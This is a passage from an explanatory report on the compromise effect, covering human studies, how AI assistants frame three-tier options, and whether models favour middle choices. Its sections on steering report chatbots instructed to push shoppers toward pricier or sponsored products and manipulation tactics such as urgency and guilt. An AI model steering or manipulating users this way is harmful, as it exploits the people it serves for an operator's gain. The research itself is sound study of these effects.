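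One possible reason is that people with a prevention focus compare options one attribute at a time more often than people with a promotion focus do, as Mourali and Pons (2009) found in *Regulatory fit from attribute-based versus alternative-based processing in decision making*. Comparing options this way would make it easier to notice that one lies between the others.

However, the motive may matter less than whether it fits the attributes used to describe the products. In *Motivational Compatibility and Choice Conflict*, Levav, Kivetz and Cho (2010) asked 200 students to list either their hopes, which put them in a promotion frame of mind, or their obligations, which put them in a prevention frame of mind. The students then chose among products in eight categories. Some saw laptops described by weight and warranty, which mainly help a buyer avoid trouble, and others saw laptops described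 by speed and memory.

In 21 of 32 comparisons, the compromise effect was larger when the attributes matched the motive. For camcorders described by weight and battery life, it was 11 points among students who had listed obligations and −31 points among those who had listed hopes. Individual figures like these are unreliable because each of the experiment's 12 conditions had about 17 students, but the overall pattern was statistically significant.

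When the attributes didn't match, students tended to choose the extremes, which Levav and colleagues call picking your poison. Their explanation is that each extra point of loss hurts less than the one before. If the pain equals the square root of the loss, one loss of 6 points causes 2.45 units of pain, while two losses of 3 points cause 3.46, which makes the middle option unattractive. When people count gains instead, the same curve makes the middle attractive.

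Another of their experiments found the same contrast between things people want, such as sunny days, and things they want to avoid, such as rainy days. A guess based on these consumer choices is that an assistant that describes three bakery plans by profit and new customers might draw more owners to the middle than one that describes them by debt and risk of closure.

### A habit of avoiding extremes

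Some people may prefer the middle across many kinds of choices. UCLA Anderson Review's *Consumers Habitually Seek the Middle Ground* summarizes a 2017 paper in which Simonson, Sela and Sood argue that avoiding extremes is partly an ingrained habit. Simonson and Sela's earlier research on twins suggested that people may partly inherit this tendency.

The 2017 paper also describes then-unpublished research by Drolet and Hastie, who gave nearly 200 people aged 18 to 90 three choices involving baseball tickets, ice cream and binoculars. Young adults chose the middle option 41% of the time, and older participants nearly 61%. In a video game with four such choices, children aged 7 to 8 chose the middle option an average of 2 times out of 4, and children a year older averaged 2.5.

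These figures count middle choices, so they don't measure the compromise effect. Older people might simply prefer medium-priced seats.

Simonson, Sela and Sood don't think the habit of choosing the middle is fixed. People may not know they have it, and some may resist it once they do, because always compromising can look like weakness.

### A few seconds to decide

Dhar, Nowlis and Sherman (2000), in *Trying hard or hardly trying*, found that time pressure weakened the compromise effect. They were testing whether people choose the middle option to save effort or because they compare the options closely. The result supports the second explanation, since hurrying people who wanted to save effort should have strengthened the effect.

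Earlier researchers had given people 15 seconds to choose. In *Testing the effect of time pressure on asymmetric dominance and compromise decoys*, Pettibone (2012) considered this a long time for three options with two attributes. In his preliminary study, people with no limit took about 8 seconds. He therefore showed 84 students each set of products for 2, 4, 6 or 8 seconds, then hid the figures and told them to choose as fast as possible.

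The compromise effect was significant at 6 and 8 seconds, but there was no sign of it at 2 or 4. At those shorter times, students chose the added extreme option 34% of the time, about as often as if they had been guessing. The attraction effect was already significant at 4 seconds, perhaps because people need less time to spot an inferior decoy than a compromise.

People seem to need several seconds to work out which option is in the middle. This fits the longer thinking times that Simonson and Guo associated with middle choices, but we can learn little from it about a bakery owner who spends an afternoon reading three plans. Hurrying people may also push them toward the top of a range. Nowlis found in *The effect of time pressure on the choice between brands that differ* that consumers under time pressure were more likely to choose high-quality brands and top-of-the-line models.

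In *Fast, Then Slow*, Gaudeul and Crosetto (2023) studied how the attraction effect changes when people can revise their choices. In their second experiment, 198 people in Grenoble looked for the cheapest petrol among offers that showed a quantity and a total price, but not the price per litre. They had 20 seconds for each set, with an incentive to choose quickly and revise later. The effect rose in the first few seconds, then fell to about a third of its peak. In an earlier experiment with 111 people, it had disappeared.

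People favoured the extreme offers, so there was no ordinary compromise effect to track. This reverse effect also grew at first and then shrank, but it remained after 20 seconds. Gaudeul and Crosetto suggest that the extreme offers were easier to evaluate because people could almost ignore one of the two numbers. The task also had right answers that people could work out by arithmetic. When people prefer the middle because they don't know what they want, thinking longer may change their choice less.

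Mental fatigue is harder to assess. *Deciding Without Resources* (Pocheptsova, Amir and colleagues, 2009) found a larger attraction effect among people who had just done a task that required self-control, according to Gaudeul and Crosetto. Fatigue may instead weaken the compromise effect, since Pettibone's results suggest that noticing a compromise takes more work than noticing an inferior decoy. There is also some doubt about how much self-control tasks deplete people.

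### Cash and cards

Hung and colleagues argue that paying in cash hurts more than paying by card, and that this pain makes buyers focus more on disadvantages and favour an option without a large one, such as the middle one. In their first study, 364 students imagined buying a USB stick either in cash or by card. A second study used thermos bottles and boxes of chocolates with 420 other students, who had a chance of receiving the products. The table shows the middle option's share relative to its original rival.

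| Product | Cash, two options | Cash, three options | Card, two options | Card, three options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| USB stick | 48% | 69% | 51% | 48% |
| Thermos bottle | 48% | 64% | 55% | 47% |
| Chocolates | 45% | 71% | 55% | 50% |

The compromise effect appeared for all three products with cash and for none with cards, where the small drops could be due to chance. The proposed explanation, that the pain of paying causes the difference, is less convincing than the pattern itself. If that is right, the difference should be largest among people who find spending painful. In a third study with 480 people, however, the difference between cash and card was significant only among those who spend easily. The paper nonetheless presents this result as support for its theory.

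The theory is also hard to reconcile with the smaller compromise effect that Müller found in real purchases, although something other than real payment may have reduced it.

### When an end option looks balanced

An option can look like the compromise without being in the middle. Chernev (2004), in *Extremeness Aversion and Attribute-Balance Effects in Choice*, asked 360 students to choose cordless phones, wines and sunscreens. Each product had ratings for two attributes on the same scale, such as points out of 100 or stars.

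Suppose three phones score 60 and 60, 70 and 50, and 80 and 40. The second phone lies between the others, but the first has equal scores, which Chernev calls being balanced. Averaged across the products, students strongly preferred the balanced option wherever it was:

| Position of the balanced option | Share choosing the balanced option | Share choosing the middle option |
|---|---|---|
| No balanced option | | 44% |
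| In the middle | 59% | 59% |
| At an end | 57% to 60% | 21% |

Balance could reverse the compromise effect. Adding an extreme option raised the middle option's relative share by 6 points when none of the options was balanced, but lowered it by 12 points when the added extreme was balanced.

In a second experiment, Chernev asked 281 students which option was the safe or compromise choice. When the balanced option was at an end, 66% named it and 20% named the middle one. One student explained that "because it's 50-50, you can't go wrong." In *Context Effects without a Context*, Chernev (2005) found the same pattern among 429 students choosing electronic devices. The middle option's share was 47% to 48% when no option was balanced, and 26% to 31% when an end option was balanced.

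Balance can't explain the Minolta result, because nobody can say whether a price in dollars equals a set of camera features. Balance matters more when someone rates each option's attributes on the same scale. The adviser's plan B in the earlier examples scored 6 on both safety and gain, so real clients might like it for its equal scores as well as its middle position. An assistant that gives a plan 5 out of 10 for both safety and profit could make it look moderate even if the other two plans were bolder.

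### When the options come from an adviser

A client expects an adviser to choose options with her in mind, unlike a shop, which stocks the same cameras for everyone. That expectation could strengthen or weaken the compromise effect, depending on whether she trusts the adviser.

A bakery owner who has described her savings, staff and ambitions to an adviser may assume that the adviser chose the range of plans to suit her. The middle plan then looks like the adviser's best guess, with a safer plan on one side and a bolder one on the other. She has more reason to choose it than the tourist has to choose the middle cup of lemonade, which only reflects what other customers drink.

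If she suspects the adviser earns more from the middle plan, she may think the other two were included to steer her toward it. Suppose she thinks a middle plan has an 80% chance of suiting her best if the adviser is honest, but only a 30% chance if the adviser is steering her. The overall chance is 75% if she is 90% sure the adviser is honest, but 40% if she is only 20% sure.

The adviser's identity might also make no difference, because loss aversion and pairwise comparison depend on the plans' attributes, no matter who chose the plans. By Prelec's estimate, inference explains only part of the effect, so some of it should remain even when people distrust the adviser.

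Research on advice provides only indirect evidence. In the French robo-advisor trial, explaining a recommendation didn't produce the expected increase in acceptance, which is a slight reason to doubt that visible tailoring makes advice more persuasive. Advisers may also be drawn to the middle, as Guthrie's law students were when they advised a client. Hung and colleagues cite research suggesting that people may be more inclined to compromise when choosing for someone they aren't close to.

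Information about what other people expect can also override the pull toward the middle. Du and Li (2022), in *Study on the Compromise Effect Under the Influence of Normative Reference Group*, asked Chinese students where they would take a guest to dinner. The middle of three restaurants had a 63% share when the guest usually went to places like the cheapest one, 84% when they were like the middle one, and 31% when they were like the most expensive one.

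Each group had only 30 to 35 students. Du and Li compared all three with the same earlier group, which had chosen between two restaurants without knowing the guest's habits. Knowing that a guest likes the middle restaurant would make it more attractive in a pair too, so the study can't show how much the guest's habits changed the compromise effect itself.

Research on where products come from offers a rough parallel to distrust. *The Impact of a Product's Country-of-Origin on Compromise and Attraction Effects* (Chuang and Yen, 2007) tested whether a country's good or bad image changes the size of both effects. The parallel is only rough because a buyer who distrusts a product's origin may still trust the person who selected the options.

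No published experiment appears to vary both the type of adviser and the position of an option. A good experiment would give every owner the same descriptions of the market stall and the second shop, and show a random half the bold plan as well. It would also randomly assign owners to be told that the plans came from a human expert or an AI assistant, and that the adviser earned a flat fee or a commission on the second shop. Another group would learn that a computer had drawn the plans at random from a long list. The adviser shouldn't recommend any plan, since owners might then follow the recommendation whatever the plan's position.

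The trust prediction is that adding the bold plan will raise the second shop's relative share most when the adviser is an expert on a flat fee. The suspicion prediction is that a commission will shrink this rise. If the rise is the same in every condition, including the random one, inference probably isn't the cause. The researchers would need about 800 owners in each of the four groups being compared to have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference in the rise between two types of adviser. That count excludes owners who chose the bold plan.

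The table compares the moderators, including the two predictions about advisers that remain untested.

| Moderator | Likely influence on the compromise effect | Evidence | Tested with advice? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain preferences | Stronger | Moderate | No |
| Self-confidence | Weaker | Limited | No |
| Familiarity with the options | Unclear | One paper, in which the effect was reversed | No |
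| Expertise | Unclear | Very little | No |
| Motive to avoid losses | Stronger, perhaps only if the attributes fit | Mixed | No |
| Habit and older age | More middle choices | Limited, and not a direct test of the effect | No |
| Only a few seconds to decide | Weaker | Fairly good | No |
| Chance to revise | Unclear | One task, in which the effect was reversed | No |
| Mental fatigue | Unclear, perhaps weaker | Weak | No |
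| Paying by card | Weaker | Consistent for three products, but the cause is doubtful | No |
| Balanced option at an end | Weaker or reversed | Good, though mainly from one researcher | No |
| Other people's expectations | Toward whatever they expect | Weak | No, only with a guest's habits |
| Choosing for someone else | More middle choices | Limited | Partly, with people acting as advisers |
| Trust in the adviser | Stronger, in theory | No direct test | No |
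| Suspicion of the adviser | Weaker, in theory | No direct test | No |

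## How does an AI assistant decide what counts as the middle?

When a bakery owner asks an assistant for a cautious, a moderate and a bold plan, she sets the number of plans and their order of risk, but she doesn't say how bold the bold one should be. The assistant could suggest opening three new shops or ten for the bold plan, and the moderate plan would then be whatever falls between that and the cautious one.

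### Where the three plans come from

An assistant's answers come from a language model, a program that writes text to fit the text it has received. The simplest reason an assistant offers three tiers of options is that the user asked for them. But someone who asks only how to grow a bakery may also get three tiers, which can come from the model's training, a developer's instructions or a built-in tool for presenting choices.

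Models learn from text that includes many sets of three options, such as small, medium and large sizes or basic, standard and premium packages. Developers then adjust the models using people's ratings of their answers. If raters like answers that offer an option for everyone, training will make such answers more common. This explanation is plausible, but no published study seems to have counted how often assistants offer three tiers without being asked.

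There is some evidence that people think well of the compromises models write. In *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to write compromises for moral dilemmas, and had two experts score a sample out of 100. For parity between the two sides, OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 80 and people averaged 57. In head-to-head comparisons, GPT-5's compromises won 65% of the time on balance but only 50% on feasibility, where two other models did better. A moderate plan can seem very even-handed without being the most practical one. The researchers told the models to compromise, so the scores don't show how often models do it unprompted.

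Developers can also write the tiers into a product's instructions. Anthropic's *Feature Dev*, a plugin for the coding agent Claude Code, has more than 256,000 installs. According to its documentation, *Feature Development Plugin*, it launches two or three agents to design a new feature. One looks for the smallest change, another for the most maintainable design, and another for a "pragmatic balance" of speed and quality. In the sample output, which adds a login method, Claude recommends the balanced design. The documentation also tells users to trust the recommendation if they feel overwhelmed, and to pick the pragmatic option when in doubt.

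Claude is supposed to recommend whichever design fits the task, so it could choose another. But the developer decided to include a balanced option before any user had described a project.

Many coding agents also have a tool for asking multiple-choice questions. With Anthropic's tool, Claude writes up to four questions at a time, each with two to four options, and app developers can add a box where users can type a different answer. Google's *Ask User Tool* describes a similar tool in Gemini CLI, where each option has a label of one to five words and a brief explanation. Google replaced Gemini CLI with a newer agent for non-paying users in June 2026, according to *Gemini CLI planning tools*. GitHub (2026) added such a tool to its Copilot CLI in January.

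Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* points out that the agent can then offer options instead of guessing what the user wants. That is an advantage over deciding silently. The options don't have to be tiers. One of Google's examples asks which of two databases to use, which has no middle answer. But a limit of four options forces the model to leave out most of what it could have offered, and the options it keeps set the ends of the range. Microsoft's *Plan work with agents in VS Code* advises users who are unsure how to answer an agent's questions to ask for a recommendation and an explanation of the trade-offs, which gives the agent even more influence over the choice.

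Other assistants start with a target and add options on either side. Amazon's Help Me Decide feature uses AI to recommend a product based on a customer's browsing and purchases. Customers who want more choice can also see a budget option and an upgrade. CyberGuy's *Amazon’s new AI tool helps you decide faster* lists the on-screen order as budget pick, top pick and upgrade pick, with the recommended product in the middle. This arrangement could be range framing, or Amazon may simply want to serve customers with different budgets. As with a robo-advisor's recommended tier, strong sales of the top pick wouldn't show that its position helped.

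### What the composer can change

The adviser's plans from earlier show how much the end points could matter. Suppose an assistant drops A, the safest plan, and adds D, an even bolder plan that scores 0 on safety and 12 on gain. The table shows each plan's safety and gain scores in brackets, with results calculated using the same square-root formula and logit rule as before.

| | A (9, 3) | B (6, 6) | C (3, 9) | D (0, 12) |
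|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value among A, B and C | √6 + √0 = 2.45 | √3 + √3 = 3.46 | √0 + √6 = 2.45 | |
| Share among A, B and C | 21% | 58% | 21% | |
| Value among B, C and D | | √6 + √0 = 2.45 | √3 + √3 = 3.46 | √0 + √6 = 2.45 |
| Share among B, C and D | | 21% | 58% | 21% |

Removing A raises the lowest gain in the set from 3 to 6, so B no longer gets any credit for gain. Adding D lowers the lowest safety from 3 to 0, so C starts to get credit for safety. C's share rises from 21% to 58% and B's falls from 58% to 21%, though neither plan has changed. If the assistant kept A and added D, B and C would tie at 38% each.

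The 47-point rise in C's share relative to B is an illustration, not a forecast. The rise was only 25 points when Benartzi and Thaler made the same kind of swap with investments. Halving every value before applying the logit rule would reduce the rise here to 25 points too, but nobody knows which scale suits business plans.

An assistant can also change the spacing between plans. If C scored 5 on safety and 7 on gain, adding it to A and B would raise B's share relative to A from 50% to 68%, rather than 73%. Experiments haven't settled whether distance matters in practice, but in the binoculars study, raising the price of the middle pair by $8 cut its share by more than half. Unlike retail prices, the costs and profits in a business plan are often the assistant's own estimates, so an optimistic forecast for the second shop could make it a more attractive compromise even if the list of plans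 stayed the same.

The attributes an assistant names can determine whether there is a middle option at all. Suppose the second shop lies between the market stall and three new shops on both risk and profit. The owner would have to run the second shop herself for 70 hours a week, compared with 50 for the stall and 60 for three shops with hired managers. The second shop looks like a compromise if the assistant lists only risk and profit, but not if it also lists working hours, because the second shop requires the most hours of the three options.

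How an assistant describes an attribute can matter more than whether it mentions it. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (2026) reports two randomized studies, with 529 people, of product recommendations explained by a language model. People chose a sustainable option no more often than chance when the explanation plainly stated that it was sustainable. The odds of a sustainable choice roughly doubled when the explanation described the benefits or mentioned that other people make such choices. Neither study tested a middle option, but an assistant that describes what a bold plan's debt would mean for the owner may influence her more than one that only gives the amount.

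Labels such as "balanced" or "pragmatic" could make a plan look like the middle one whatever its position. Nobody seems to have tested this with AI-written plans. The closest evidence is a study by Chernev, in which most students named a product whose attributes had equal ratings as the safe or compromise choice, even when it was at an end of the set.

Options don't have to be listed in order of risk. The sample output from Anthropic's plugin lists the balanced design last. Some coding agents have instructions to put the recommended option first and add "(Recommended)" to its label, so a moderate plan could come first and still be the middle option on risk. The research on table layouts and robo-advisor questionnaires suggests that order can affect choices, but it doesn't show whether people choose a moderate plan more often when it is at the top of a list or in the centre.

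A recommendation can influence choice more than an option's position does. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised its share by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund lowered the better fund's share by almost 30. Human advisers with a financial incentive were significantly less effective. The study had no middle option, and a chatbot arguing for a fund is more forceful than a tag beside a plan. Still, both shifts are larger than the roughly 10 points expected from the compromise effect in a real purchase.

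Finally, an assistant can mention a plan only to dismiss it. If it tells the bakery owner that ten new shops would be reckless, three may seem restrained. Simonson's students responded to a battery they couldn't choose, which suggests that a dismissed plan could still affect the owner's choice. If a client choosing among A, B and C still compared them with a D that the assistant had ruled out, the square-root formula predicts that C's share relative to B would rise from 27% to 50%. Mentioning the larger plan could also backfire, because a warning about the debt needed for ten shops might make the owner more nervous about borrowing for three.

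### A range written for one person

Language models are "emergent choice architects," according to *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026). They put together a small set of brands when someone asks, although no manager has chosen them. To find out how often a model suggests its products, a company has to ask the model questions and examine the answers, because there is no shelf, search ranking or stock list to inspect.

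Repeating a question works reasonably well for brands of toothpaste, but less well for plans that depend on what the assistant knows about the user. Copilot CLI can store preferences from earlier sessions, according to GitHub, and Amazon's feature draws on shopping history. Suppose an assistant remembers that a bakery owner once turned down a loan, so it writes three less risky plans for her. Opening a second shop, the moderate plan for most owners, might now be her bold one. She would see the same three labels as everyone else and have no way of knowing that her range had shifted.

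That may be good personal advice, but she can no longer tell from the set what is moderate for a bakery. The tourist in the café could learn from the menu because it reflected what many customers drank, while the bakery owner's range may reflect a single remark she made about a loan.

Findings from shops may not carry over to personalized sets of options. In randomized experiments on a film recommendation platform, Mousavi, Adamopoulos and Bockstedt (2023) found that an inferior decoy increased demand for the target film when recommendations weren't personalized. When they were personalized, the decoy reduced demand for the target and made people more likely to choose nothing. This shows that personalization can reverse a context effect, though the experiments tested the attraction effect, and the compromise effect may behave differently.

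### Steering with and without intent

An operator, a business that builds a product on a model, can instruct the model to steer users. Zac and Gal tested this by giving 265 people €15 to buy an item of clothing on Amazon and letting them keep whatever they didn't spend. Some used ordinary search, and others had help from ChatGPT, Gemini or a version of ChatGPT instructed to steer them toward more expensive products. The customized version raised spending the most, by over a euro on average, but the products people bought had no better ratings.

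The ordinary chatbots also increased spending, although nobody had told them to. Zac and Gal attribute this partly to the products people saw, because chatbots favour established brands while Amazon's search favours bestsellers. Models may have learned this preference from training text that mentions famous brands more often, but the experiment can't show where it came from. Zac and Gal also found that chatbots instructed to steer shoppers used slightly more positive and emotional language. In one conversation, a chatbot acknowledged that the shopper could buy a cheaper black T-shirt, then asked why they wouldn't "invest just a bit more."

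A larger experiment gives less reason to worry about unintended steering. About 2,000 people browsed e-books, and AI agents instructed to persuade tripled the rate at which people selected sponsored titles, compared with traditional search, according to *Princeton Study Reveals Chatbots' Power to Manipulate Consumers* (2026). People who chatted with an AI that had no such instructions selected sponsored titles no more often than people who used search. But the two experiments measured different things, so a chatbot could lead people to spend more on clothes without making them more likely to choose a sponsored book.

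Research on intentional steering has mostly examined what agents say about the options. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025) reports an experiment with 233 people and classifies the tactics its agents used. The most common was "pleasure induction," which made up 30% of tactics in financial decisions and 46% in emotional ones. Others included charm, urgency and guilt. None of the named categories covers changing the range of options, so a reviewer who checked conversations against this list could miss that tactic.

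Developers can also steer users by accident. In February 2026, *feat(plan): update planning workflow to encourage multi-select with descriptions of options* (Adib234, 2026) changed the Gemini CLI agent's instructions so that it would describe options in more detail and more often let users select several. The aim was to help users make better decisions. The instructions for testing the change cover whether the model uses multi-select questions more often, but not what users then choose. If longer descriptions made the boldest option sound more dangerous, users might shift toward a moderate one even though no developer intended it.

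A user can't tell these causes apart by reading one answer. An assistant could recommend a moderate plan in the same words whether the plan earns the operator a commission, reflects a habit from training or sounds good because of a change in formatting.

### What people choose from AI-written options

The moral dilemmas from Choi and colleagues provide the closest test of how people respond to AI-written compromises. The researchers collected choices between the two original options in each of 307 dilemmas, and also among four options after adding a compromise and a "reframed" alternative that changed the terms of the conflict. People wrote the two added options for 164 dilemmas, and GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143.

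Five people judged each set of four. The compromise won the vote in 35% of dilemmas when a person had written it and 38% when GPT-5 had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both figures are well above the 25% that an even split would give, so people liked the compromises from both.

But the compromise was a new option, like the lesser verdicts Vidmar offered his jurors, so people may have chosen it on its merits. Choi and colleagues didn't move an existing option from the end of a set to the middle, and no other published experiment with AI-written options seems to have done so.

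An assistant may not have much influence on what people choose. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a study with 572 participants, some of whom served as advisers. The others decided how much of a possible £97 lottery prize to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with a human adviser and some with nobody. Neither kind of advice changed what people did with the money. But they were choosing an amount rather than picking from plans that the model had written.

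A well-known effect can be hard to detect in a chat. In *The Influence of Prior Discourse on Conversational Agent-Driven Decision-Making*, Pilli and Nallur (2025) tested whether people in a chat show status-quo bias, a tendency to keep things as they are. The 756 participants did a simple or a complex task in conversation, then faced one of three decisions adapted from classic experiments. After the simple task, the results agreed with earlier research for two of the decisions. The complex task moved the results in the expected direction, but the bias was statistically significant in only one case.

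There is direct evidence that chatbots can change choices by promoting an option, and that the wording of an AI-written explanation matters. Zac and Gal's results suggest that the selection of products matters too, although their chatbots also changed the descriptions. The claims about end points, spacing, labels, order and dismissed options rest instead on research with consumer goods, investments and questionnaires. Replacing the market stall with a ten-shop plan might raise the share of bakery owners choosing three shops by 25 points, as a similar swap did with investments, or it might have almost no effect, as when Heydari added a third patient to the ventilator choice.

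## Do AI models themselves favour the middle option?

AI models also choose from sets of options. A shopping agent, a model that browses and buys on someone's behalf, picks from a range set by a seller. An assistant that has written three plans for a bakery owner may recommend one. Companies can also test a page of options on simulated users, which are models instructed to answer as particular people would. If models favour the middle, a seller could steer the agent, and the assistant might recommend the moderate plan because of its position. If people favour the middle and models don't, simulated users would miss the effect the company was testing for.

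Models may favour the middle option because they learn from text that people wrote, including reviews that recommend the mid-range product and textbooks that describe the compromise effect. But some of the proposed human causes, such as weighing losses more heavily than gains, may be weak or absent in models. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) estimated how heavily models weigh losses in gambles with a possible gain and a possible loss. A value of 1 means losses and gains count equally. The estimates ranged from 0.88 for GPT-4o mini to 1.585 for Llama 4 Maverick, far below the human benchmark.

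In the earlier example of the adviser's three plans, the middle plan scored highest because each point of disadvantage counted twice as much as a point of advantage. With a weight of 1.585 instead of 2, it would still score highest, but by less. With a weight of 0.88, it would fall slightly behind the other two. So if loss aversion were the only cause of the compromise effect, many models should show little or none of it. But loss aversion probably isn't the only cause in people, and weighing a gamble is not the same as comparing products.

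### Five hundred people and their digital twins

In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested the compromise effect directly on digital twins. A digital twin is a model given detailed information about one person and told to answer as that person. The researchers created each twin by giving the April 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 one person's answers to more than 500 questions about demographics, personality, thinking skills and economic preferences.

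In one of their 19 preregistered studies, 501 people made three imaginary purchases from printers, televisions and phone plans described by price and quality. They chose once from a pair of products, once from a set with an inferior decoy, and once from a set with an extreme option that put the target in the middle. The researchers wrote new descriptions so that GPT-4.1 could not have seen them in training, then gave each twin the same choices as its human counterpart.

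The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the study's regression coefficients, of how adding a third option changed the odds of choosing the target.

| Third option | People | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Inferior decoy (attraction effect) | × 1.4 (*p* = 0.01) | × 0.6 (*p* = 0.10) |
| Extreme option (compromise effect) | × 1.1 (*p* = 0.38) | × 0.3 (*p* < 0.001) |

People showed an attraction effect but no significant compromise effect. The twins showed neither, and they were much less likely to choose the target when it was in the middle.

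The twins may still have shown a compromise effect in the weak sense, because the analysis measured the target's absolute share, not its share relative to the rival. Suppose 90% of twins choose the target from a pair and 10% choose its rival. With an extreme option added, 76% choose the target, 4% the rival and 20% the new option. The odds of choosing the target have fallen by about two-thirds, as they did in the study, but its share relative to the rival has risen from 90% to 95%.

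The human result also doesn't rule out a compromise effect. Other experiments have found only weak effects on absolute share, and the margin of error here allows for a rise from 50% to about 60%. Peng and colleagues did find a significant compromise effect among people who took longer to answer, though they had not preregistered that analysis. This fits Pettibone's finding that the effect takes several seconds to appear.

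The new product descriptions were an important precaution, because a model that favours the middle Minolta camera might be reproducing a published result. In another of the 19 studies, the researchers tested default effects with a famous question about organ donation and a less familiar one about green energy. People showed a default effect only for green energy, and twins showed one only for organ donation. When the question said they were already registered as donors, 88% of twins stayed registered, compared with 61% of people. The twins probably showed this effect because GPT-4.1 had seen the organ donation experiment in its training text.

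Newer models may respond differently. The researchers also built twins from GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and other models, and these still matched people only modestly overall. That comparison covered all 19 studies together, so it doesn't show whether a newer model would favour a middle printer.

### How context changes a model's choice

*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) reports a larger experiment on a different kind of context. The experiment builds on a theory by Bordalo and colleagues that people first use the setting and their past experience to decide what kind of choice they face, which then determines the features they pay attention to. A shopper in an organic farm store may see jam as a luxury and focus on its quality, while the same shopper in a convenience store may see it as a staple and focus on its price.

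The researchers tested 12 models: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek v4 Pro, Qwen 3.7 Plus, GLM 5.2, four sizes of Qwen 3 and three sizes of Gemma 3. Each question offered a standard and a premium version of a product. A sentence before the question suggested buying either for pleasure or for a practical purpose. For example, it might say that the shopper had earned a small reward and wanted a treat, or that this was an ordinary purchase.

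Every model chose the premium version more often when the sentence suggested pleasure, on average more than twice as often. The treat sentence had the largest effect. Paying with a gift card instead of from a checking account had the smallest effect, but still raised premium choices by 36%. These effects are in the same direction as those in earlier research on people, although Sun and colleagues did not ask people the same questions.

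The theory also predicts that a shopper buying for pleasure will become more sensitive to quality and less sensitive to price. In the ten models where the researchers could measure this, both changes occurred in only 26% of the combinations of model and sentence type. Doubling the premium version's price relative to the standard version's did reduce premium choices by 15 points on average, and doubling its relative quality raised them by 44, so the models weren't choosing at random. Their choices shifted much as people's do, but apparently for different reasons.

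More capable models were not reliably less sensitive to context. The largest Gemma 3 model was about three times as sensitive as the smallest, but the two largest Qwen 3 models were less sensitive than the two smaller ones. Step-by-step reasoning didn't reduce the effect in any of the four Qwen 3 models and significantly increased it in two. These results give reason to doubt that context effects will disappear as models improve, at least for this kind of context.

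None of these questions tested the compromise effect, because each offered only two options, so there was no middle one. But the materials would suit such a test well. The researchers had five versions of each product, ordered by price and quality, and always paired neighbouring ones. Someone could show a model the second and third versions, then add the fourth and see whether the model chooses the third over the second more often.

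### Decoys, list order and blended answers

The attraction effect is one of several other findings about models that are easy to mistake for a preference for the middle. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Itzhak and colleagues that found this effect in models trained to follow instructions. The result for GPT-4.1 twins was different, perhaps because the models and materials differed.

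A model may also respond to an option's place on the page instead of its place in the range. The same paper cites a test of shopping agents based on Claude, GPT-4.1 and Gemini, in which 77% of choices came from the top half of the products on display. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) found that the order of two options matters most when they are close in value. This is a problem for tests of the compromise effect, which normally use such options. If a researcher always lists three cameras from cheapest to most expensive, a model that favours the first item will seem to avoid the middle. A fair test would use all six possible orders of the cameras.

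Choi and colleagues also gave 15 models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen, Llama and Mistral families their four-option moral dilemmas, in which one option is a compromise that combines two positions. Like the human participants, most of the models chose the compromise most often, and some closed models chose it in about half of cases or more. The models, like the participants, may have chosen it on its merits.

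This result is still relevant to an assistant that ranks its own plans. If it tends to favour blended answers, it may recommend the second shop to many bakery owners whatever else is on the list. To test whether the range matters too, a researcher could compare its choices with and without the bold plan. The plans would need to keep the same wording, because rewriting them might also change how attractive they sound.

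### Can a range steer an agent that buys for someone?

Sellers can influence shopping agents. *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) varied prices, ratings, product order and persuasive wording, and found large, predictable shifts in what several agents chose, according to *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026). The 2026 paper also describes simulated bargaining in which selling agents got higher prices when instructed to anchor the negotiation. It is less clear that sellers could influence agents by adding an extreme option. The closest evidence comes from the twins, where the target option lost absolute share.

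How much the range of options matters may depend on what the user has asked for. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026), researchers told Gemini 3.1 Pro to choose as a student on a budget, and price alone perfectly predicted its choices. An agent like that would buy the $170 Minolta whether or not the $470 one was on sale. The seller could make it spend more only by removing the $170 camera, and it would then buy the $240 one.

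The same work found the opposite problem when Gemini 3 Pro was given the role of a business traveller and examples of expensive choices. The model then seemed to treat a higher price as a sign of greater comfort. An agent that chose cameras this way would buy the $470 camera as soon as it appeared. Both agents would be responding to the range of options without being drawn to the middle.

An agent with vaguer instructions has more room to weigh price against quality, and small changes can affect how it does so. *PriceBench* (2026) tested booking agents on sets of two or three options. The agents were fairly consistent in whether they generally preferred low prices or high quality, but not in how much they would pay for quality. Giving Gemma 2 9B a persona raised that amount from $70 to $215, and step-by-step reasoning lowered Phi-4 Mini's from $1,020 to $147. With shifts that large, a seller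 might gain more by influencing how the agent values quality than by making its product the middle option.

For now, the clearest danger is that a seller will leave out the option an agent would otherwise have picked. An agent that searches several shops is less exposed to this, because no single seller controls which options it sees.

### Can simulated users stand in for people?

Suppose a company wants to know whether adding a bold plan makes bakery owners more likely to choose the second shop. Surveying simulated owners would be cheaper and faster than surveying real ones, but the evidence so far suggests it could give the wrong answer. In the study by Peng and colleagues, adding an extreme option sharply reduced the target's share among twins but made no significant difference among people. With a similar result, the company could wrongly conclude that a bold plan would drive owners away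 from the second shop.

One reason is that simulated people are too alike. The twins' answers varied less than the human answers on 154 of the 164 measures in the 19 studies. A shift in shares depends on how many people are close to changing their minds. If real owners split evenly between the stall and the second shop, adding a bolder plan could lead many of those who prefer the stall to choose the second shop instead. If 95% of simulated owners already choose the second shop, at most 5% can switch to it.

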